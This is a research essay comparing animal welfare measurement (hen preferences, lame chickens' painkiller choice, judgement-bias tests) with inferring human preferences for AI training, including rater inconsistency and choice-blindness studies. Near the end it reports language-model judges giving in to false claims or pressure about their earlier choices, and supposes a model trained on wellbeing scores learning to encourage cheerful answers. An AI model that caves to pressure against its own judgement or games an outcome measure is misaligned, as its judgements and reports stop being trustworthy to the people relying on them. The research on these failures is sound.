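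Wu and colleagues analysed 159 sequences made up of ten syllables. They treated the current syllable as the state and the next one as the action, so their algorithm estimated how rewarding it was to go from, say, sniffing to grooming. Dopamine varies even when the same transition is repeated, so they estimated a range of rewards for each transition instead of a single number.

The average inferred reward correlated with average dopamine at about 0.3. The algorithm didn't use the dopamine recordings to infer the rewards, so the correlation is evidence that behaviour carries some information about the brain signal. But a correlation of 0.3 means that one measure accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

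Correlations can be much higher in simulations, where researchers write the rewards themselves. Wang and colleagues' method reached 0.96 in a small grid, and Wu and colleagues' reached 0.92 for the total reward of a simulated running robot. The lower correlation for mice could mean that mice don't make decisions the way the algorithm assumes, that dopamine isn't the reward they pursue, or both.

Wu and colleagues also found that the estimated rewards resembled dopamine signals more closely when the model allowed a lopsided distribution. They chose that shape partly because earlier research had found lopsided dopamine signals, so the resemblance does not come from the behavioural data alone. They do not claim to have recovered the mice's one true reward function.

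Even a perfect correlation would not establish what the reward was. Dopamine is more closely tied to wanting than to liking, so a match would not show that the mice enjoyed grooming. It might not show that they wanted to groom either, because dopamine can strengthen whatever behaviour it accompanies, and an algorithm may give common transitions high rewards simply because they are common, as in Rawat and Rust's example. It would be useful to test whether the inferred rewards match dopamine better than a simple count of each transition does.

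### Inferring people's goals

AI developers can already apply these methods to human behaviour at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system by Barnes and colleagues that inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16–24%. Predicting what drivers choose is a large part of recommending routes on familiar roads.

Predicting a person's choices is less helpful when the system can change what they know or what options they have. Suppose someone always books flights with the same expensive airline. They may value its service, or they may not know that a cheaper airline flies the same route. Both explanations predict the next booking equally well. But an assistant that assumes they value the service will keep booking the expensive flight, while one that suspects they don't know about the cheaper airline will mention it.

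If an algorithm divides a person's conversations with a chatbot into several goals, a developer still has to decide how many to keep and what to call them. The mouse results suggest that behaviour alone will often not settle these questions, and people are harder cases than mice in a maze. A water port is easy to find on a map, but a person's wish for reassurance, independence or an honest opinion has no such visible marker. A developer who labels one goal "wants reassurance" and trains the chatbot to provide it may be relying on a label no better supported than "tired" was for the mice.

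The maze evidence was strongest where the experimenters had intervened beforehand by making one group thirsty. Developers who analyse only logs of past behaviour have made no such intervention, but they can make a harmless one by giving people information and seeing whether their choices change. If the traveller switches airlines after hearing about the cheaper flight, the earlier bookings probably reflected ignorance more than loyalty. If the traveller doesn't switch, loyalty becomes more likely, though habit is still possible.

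## Checking choices against other evidence

Telling the traveller about the cheaper flight uses a second choice to test what the first one meant. Welfare scientists also look for evidence other than choices. Kirkden and Pajor write that nobody can observe an animal's feelings directly, but that researchers can measure the correlates and consequences of those feelings. Besides watching what an animal chooses, researchers can keep it in conditions it cannot control and look for signs of deprivation, frustration or distress. Mason and colleagues used both methods when they measured stress hormones in mink that had worked to reach a pool and then lost access to it.

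If hens choose litter and are also calmer and healthier when they live on it, their choice is much better evidence about their welfare than it would be alone.

### Comparing hens' choices with their health and behaviour

For about 30 years, researchers pursued these two approaches largely in isolation. Nicol, Caplen and colleagues (2009), in *Associations between welfare indicators and environmental choice in laying hens*, then tested whether they agree. Over 40 weeks, 60 hens lived in three environments, which they experienced in pairs. For each pair, the researchers recorded more than 100 measurements per hen and tested which environment she chose. They then looked for measurements that differed between the environments hens chose and the ones they rejected. In the environments they chose, hens tended to have:

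- lower body temperature and blood glucose
- a lower ratio of heterophils to lymphocytes, two kinds of white blood cell whose balance shifts under stress
- weaker reactions to anything new
- better digestion of their feed
- more self-grooming

Different types of hen preferred different environments. The analysis adjusted for this, so the associations are with living in a chosen environment, whichever one that was.

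Many measures that scientists had believed to be valid signs of welfare were not associated with choice. Those measures may be poor, or hens may choose for other reasons, and we can't tell which from the comparison alone. With more than 100 measures and the usual 5% threshold, about five would appear to be associated with choice by chance, so it matters which associations are found again in further studies.

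In *Assessing animal welfare*, Paul, Browne and colleagues repeated some of the measures with another 60 hens. Half lived in pens with things most hens prefer, including deep wood shavings, a dustbath and high perches, and got treats such as sweetcorn and cheese. The others had half the space, a wire floor, four hours of white noise a day and small frights such as recorded dog barks. At six and 24 weeks, the hens in the better pens had drier droppings, as in earlier experiments. This is consistent with lower stress, because chicks given a stress-related hormone drink more and produce much wetter droppings. At the end of the experiment, the hens in the better pens also had a lower pulse when held.

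Some other differences are weaker evidence about how the hens felt. The hens in the better pens had shorter claws and stronger leg bones, probably because they could scratch and forage in the shavings. These differences are good for a hen's health, but they would probably appear however she felt about her pen.

Finally, each hen made seven choices in a T-maze between a pen like her own and the kind all the hens had lived in before the experiment split them into groups. The earlier pens were plainer than the better pens, but they had wood shavings and a dustbath, which the wire-floored pens lacked. Most, but not all, of the hens that preferred their own kind of pen came from the better pens. Hens with this preference had lower blood glucose at six weeks, whichever pen they lived in. A farmer who builds for the majority may still leave some hens in a pen they would not choose, though Paul and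 colleagues note that a minority choice can also be a mistake or a visit to check on the alternative.

### Lame chickens and painkillers

A chicken doesn't know what a painkiller is, so if it eats more of a feed that contains one, it has presumably learned that this feed makes it feel better. Danbury and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Self-selection of the analgesic drug carprofen by lame broiler chickens*, using lame and sound birds from commercial flocks of broilers (chickens bred for meat). The birds could choose between two feeds, one of which contained carprofen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller.

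In a first study to find a suitable concentration of carprofen, lame birds walked better the more of the drug they ate, and they tended to eat more of it than sound birds did. In a second study with a single concentration, lame birds ate significantly more of the drugged feed than sound birds did, and it made up a larger share of the diet in lamer birds.

Walking speed gives evidence that does not depend on what the birds chose. McGeown and colleagues, in *Effect of carprofen on lameness in broiler chickens* (1999), timed birds on an obstacle course. Sound birds took about 11 seconds with or without carprofen, which rules out a drug effect that makes any chicken faster. Lame birds took about 34 seconds without the drug and 18 with it, so it closed about 70% of the gap between lame and sound birds. Carprofen reduces inflammation as well as pain, so some lame birds may have walked better partly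 because a swollen joint moved more freely.

The feeding result is less secure. *Effects of carprofen, meloxicam and butorphanol on broiler chickens' performance in mobility tests* reports that Siegel and colleagues did not replicate it in 2011. The walking tests still support the view that lameness is painful, but it is unclear whether lame chickens reliably medicate themselves.

### Judgement-bias tests

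Pulse and blood glucose can rise with excitement as well as distress. Judgement-bias tests try to measure mood more directly, on the theory that an animal in a good mood will treat an ambiguous signal as promising and one in a bad mood will treat it as a threat.

Paul and colleagues trained 24 of their hens to do this with orange circles on a screen. For half the birds, pecking a strongly coloured circle earned a mealworm and pecking a pale one brought an unpleasant puff of air. The other half learned the reverse. The researchers then showed the hens circles of intermediate colour, without reward or punishment, and counted how many each hen pecked. They treated hens that pecked more of these circles as more "optimistic".

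The hens that preferred their own kind of pen were more optimistic than the others after six weeks in their pens, but not after 24 weeks. Paul and colleagues suggest that hens may get used to good or bad conditions, as people often do. But the difference at six weeks was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of comparisons. They had also measured each hen's preference months after the six-week test. They found no relationship between the optimism scores and any of the other welfare measures, but with so few trained hens, they could not tell whether there was none or they had failed to detect it.

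Other chicken experiments conflict too. Paul and colleagues cite one in which chickens were more optimistic in a warm room they preferred than in a colder one, and another in which a stress hormone made chicks more pessimistic. Two others found no effect. One compared furnished pens with basic ones, and the other stressed hens by isolating them in an unfamiliar place.

The evidence is stronger when researchers combine species. Lagisz and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, pooled 459 results from 71 studies of 22 species. Animals in better conditions were more optimistic on average, but the effect was small across all the signals the animals saw and depended on the design of the task. A judgement-bias test can therefore add to the evidence about a group of animals, but it is too unreliable to overrule a clear preference, especially in chickens.

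### Validating an indicator when nobody can see the feeling

These methods can look circular. Researchers trust a stress hormone partly because it rises in conditions that animals avoid, and they trust avoidance partly because it coincides with raised stress hormones. If both were wrong in the same way, comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

Browning (2023), in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, calls feelings a "hidden" target of measurement. An ecologist can check a cheap estimate of biodiversity against a full survey of species, but a welfare scientist cannot check a hormone level against a direct reading of how a goat feels. Browning's answer starts by separating indicators that cause changes in welfare, such as access to food, from indicators that result from them, such as calls of distress. It then has four steps:

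1. Make a plausible assumption about one indicator. For example, biology gives good reason to assume that a goat feels better when it can eat than when it can see food but not reach it.
2. Change the assumed cause and see which possible effects change with it.
3. Repeat the test with a different assumption, such as that goats feel worse when they are isolated from other goats.
4. Use the effects that passed both tests to check other indicators.

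In 2015, Briefer and colleagues followed roughly the first three steps, recording goats' ear positions, calls and heart rates. An effect that appears with both food and company is unlikely to come from digestion or anything else specific to one of them. But a goat might still be more excited in one condition than another, so researchers also have to separate how strong a feeling is from how pleasant it is.

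Adding more tests helps only if they could go wrong for different reasons. Suppose three indicators each have a 20% chance of misleading researchers. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if all three depend on one assumption with a 10% chance of being false, the chance of a shared error is at least 10%, however many similar indicators researchers add. In *If I Could Talk to the Animals*, Browning (2019) warns that true independence is hard to achieve. Scientists often calibrate a new method against an old one, which passes on the old method's errors, and they can't always identify the assumptions that two methods share.

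When indicators with different weaknesses agree, they are probably responding to the same thing, and Browning's method gives reasons to think that thing is welfare. But this evidence cannot prove that the animal consciously feels anything. Dawkins avoids that difficulty by asking whether animals are healthy and have what they want. *Should animal welfare be defined in terms of consciousness?* (2022) acknowledges a tension between how scientists define welfare and how easily they can validate its indicators, but still recommends definitions that include consciousness.

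Disagreement between indicators is harder to interpret. Paul and colleagues compare their method to finding a position on a map by taking bearings from several landmarks. If one bearing misses the point where the others cross, the navigator may have misread it. An indicator that disagrees with the others may likewise be wrong, or it may be measuring a different part of welfare. A hen can have strong bones and a low mood, so accurate indicators of each would disagree.

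### Whether speech solves the problem

People's verbal reports seem to offer a way to avoid this circularity. Browning describes a proposal by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp to start with drugs that people say make them happier or sadder, give them to animals with similar brain circuits, and see which behaviours change. This assumes that people can report their own feelings accurately enough, which is reasonable for strong moods. The assumption is harder to justify for ratings of chatbot answers, because people may have no firm view to report.

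Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions they have no opinion about. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that on some issues the same people gave almost unrelated answers when asked again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such "non-attitudes" from preferences that people construct on the spot, using whatever seems relevant. They looked for both in two collections of ratings on a 100-point scale, PRISM and the newer PluriHarms.

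Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in PRISM in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of those 136, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases were non-attitudes and 14 were constructed preferences, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model. They had already selected these 44 cases for inconsistency, so the proportions don't describe PRISM ratings in general. PRISM participants also often rated an answer beside answers from other models, which may explain some of the changes.

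They also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, but this figure is probably misleading. It closely matches the 55% rate in a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, which an appendix selects by how similar the prompts were. PRISM showed people several models' answers to the same opening message, so many of those pairs may be different answers to one question, which people had good reason to rate differently.

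PluriHarms asks people how harmful a request to an AI would be. It doesn't repeat requests, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of requests with nearly the same meaning. In 71% of the 281 comparisons, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other, and in 17% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to one request about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. These results come from only three pairs of requests, and one researcher decided that the two requests in each pair were equivalent.

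### Removing inconsistent raters

To see whether inconsistency affects the results developers would use, Ghafouri and colleagues scored each PluriHarms rater on each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

If someone's ratings of privacy requests have a variance of 300, and equally large random sets of that person's ratings have an average variance of 600, the score is 300/600, or 0.5. The theme then explains some of the variation. A score of 1 would mean that the ratings varied as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. Most people's average scores were below 1, which is evidence that their ratings were not random.

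The less consistent half of the raters also rated requests 13 points less harmful on average. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests.

The headline figure of 18.7% appears to include changes from removing the consistent raters as well as changes from removing the inconsistent ones. According to an appendix, 17 verdicts changed when every panel came from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when every panel came from the less consistent half. PluriHarms contains 150 requests, so the 17 changes are about 11% of the total, and all 28 are 18.7%.

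The score may also penalise careful judgement. Someone who gives 20 to a question about museum swords and 95 to a request for bomb instructions looks less consistent than someone who gives every request about weapons a 95, although the first person is paying more attention to the differences. Removing raters like the first could make a model stricter without making it more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters in this way improves reward models.

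They also concede that many RLHF tasks probably capture stable preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better than the other. Even an unstable preference can be worth recording. If someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference for A. They are most concerned about ambiguous questions about values, such as whether an answer is politically neutral or emotionally supportive.

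Consistency is also a limited test of validity, because raters can each be consistent while measuring different things. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting, yet both could repeat their ratings perfectly. Similarly, two welfare indicators can each be reliable but respond to different parts of an animal's life. Unlike animals, people can be asked how they understood the question, which would reveal the difference.

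### Raters who explain a choice they did not make

People's explanations of their choices can also be unreliable. In choice-blindness experiments published in 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped some of the photographs before asking for reasons. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made.

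Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with chatbot answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers and chose the better one. For four of the 20 pairs, Wu showed them the answer they had rejected on the next page, told them they had selected it and asked them to explain why. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

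| What the person wrote after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that matched the answer they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that matched the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Reasons too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, a person chose an answer that traced the link between Lucifer and the "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer was a planet, and the person praised that answer for its "specific and accurate information".

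Nobody swaps annotators' choices in normal AI training, so the experiment does not show that 91% of recorded choices are wrong. More than a third of the explanations matched the original choice, which suggests that many people had real reasons for it. Some people may have noticed a swap and kept quiet, since nine who had objected to none of their four swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also showed only one answer, while professional annotators can often see both throughout.

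The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of why someone made a choice. An annotator who says that answer A was accurate but rude may be giving the real reason or inventing a plausible one afterward. Wu suggests having annotators state their criteria before they choose, which makes it harder to fit the reasons to the choice.

The problem remains with AI judges. Wu had 15 language models choose between answers, then calmly told each that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But most of them still had their earlier reasoning in the conversation. When the conversation contained only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it rose from 1.5% to 52%. Open pressure was far more effective than false information. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the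 model to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may resist better.

### People who cannot speak

Some people with profound intellectual disabilities cannot describe their preferences, so the staff who support them use tests much like those used with animals. Pace and colleagues (1985) repeatedly offered six people 16 items, one at a time, and recorded which ones they approached. The researchers then used the items as rewards for simple actions. People usually performed an action more when the reward was an item they had often approached than when it was one they had seldom approached.

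When items are offered one at a time, someone who reaches for almost everything will seem to like all the items equally. Fisher and colleagues (1992), in *A comparison of two approaches for identifying reinforcers for persons with severe and profound disabilities*, therefore compared this method with offering two items at a time. Among the four people they tested, the paired choices showed clearer differences in preference and better predicted which items people would work for.

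These studies are small, but they answer a practical question well, because a teacher who needs an effective reward can check directly whether it works. They don't show that the person enjoys the reward or benefits from it. To find that out, carers have to look for other signs, such as facial expressions, sleep and health, as they would with an animal.

### Checks an AI developer could run

Developers usually test a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with human choices it was not trained on, but this can miss serious problems in the training data, so they need to check the feedback itself. Wu reversed some of the choices used to train two small reward models. Reversing 10% of them lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% were reversed, and the larger model's gap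 halved at about 33%. When half the choices were reversed, which leaves no information about preferences, the smaller model still tended to rank longer answers higher.

| Check | What it can reveal | Examples from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some items | Answers that change without a reason | Ghafouri and colleagues analysed repeats in PRISM, which dates from 2024 |
| Reword some items | Answers that depend on phrasing | The same team ran a small survey in which about 13% of raters were inconsistent |
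| Allow "neither" or "unsure" | Choices people make only because they have to | LMArena lets voters declare a tie |
| Ask again later | First impressions that do not last | Liang and colleagues asked shoppers again after they learned the outcome |
| Measure outcomes | Answers that people approve of but that do not help them | Kirk and colleagues measured emotional and social health after a month |

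These examples come from research projects and a public voting site, not from major laboratories' routine checks on their training data. Laboratories may run such checks without publishing them. Ghafouri and colleagues write that the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items, varied wording or dates that outsiders would need to measure consistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people are less likely to remember their answers. In their example, 500 repeats add only $250 to a $5,000 project. When the items are paired choices, someone who guesses will still repeat the same choice half the time. So if people repeat 80% of their choices, and each choice is either firm or a pure guess, then 40% of the choices are guesses.

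The result is more useful for judging a whole dataset than for judging one person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but someone who gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats could have a true consistency rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%. A developer who dismissed annotators on that evidence would lose some good ones. It would be safer to look for the kinds of question that many people answer inconsistently, then rewrite those questions or give them less weight.

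An "unsure" option works only if annotators know that choosing it won't reduce their pay. If many annotators choose it for the same item, the question may be unclear.

Delayed ratings and outcome measures take more work because the developer has to wait and then find the same people again. But they are the only checks in the table that can detect advice that people consistently like and later regret. A developer could follow up with a small random sample of users and, for example, ask those who received career advice whether they acted on it and how it turned out.

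Outcome measures can also fail once a developer trains on them. A model trained to raise scores on a wellbeing questionnaire might learn to encourage cheerful answers. Browning and Veit (2023) expect that researchers can partly overcome this kind of failure by using a variety of measures without becoming too attached to any one. A developer who kept some of those measures out of training could use them to check whether questionnaire scores were rising without people's lives improving.
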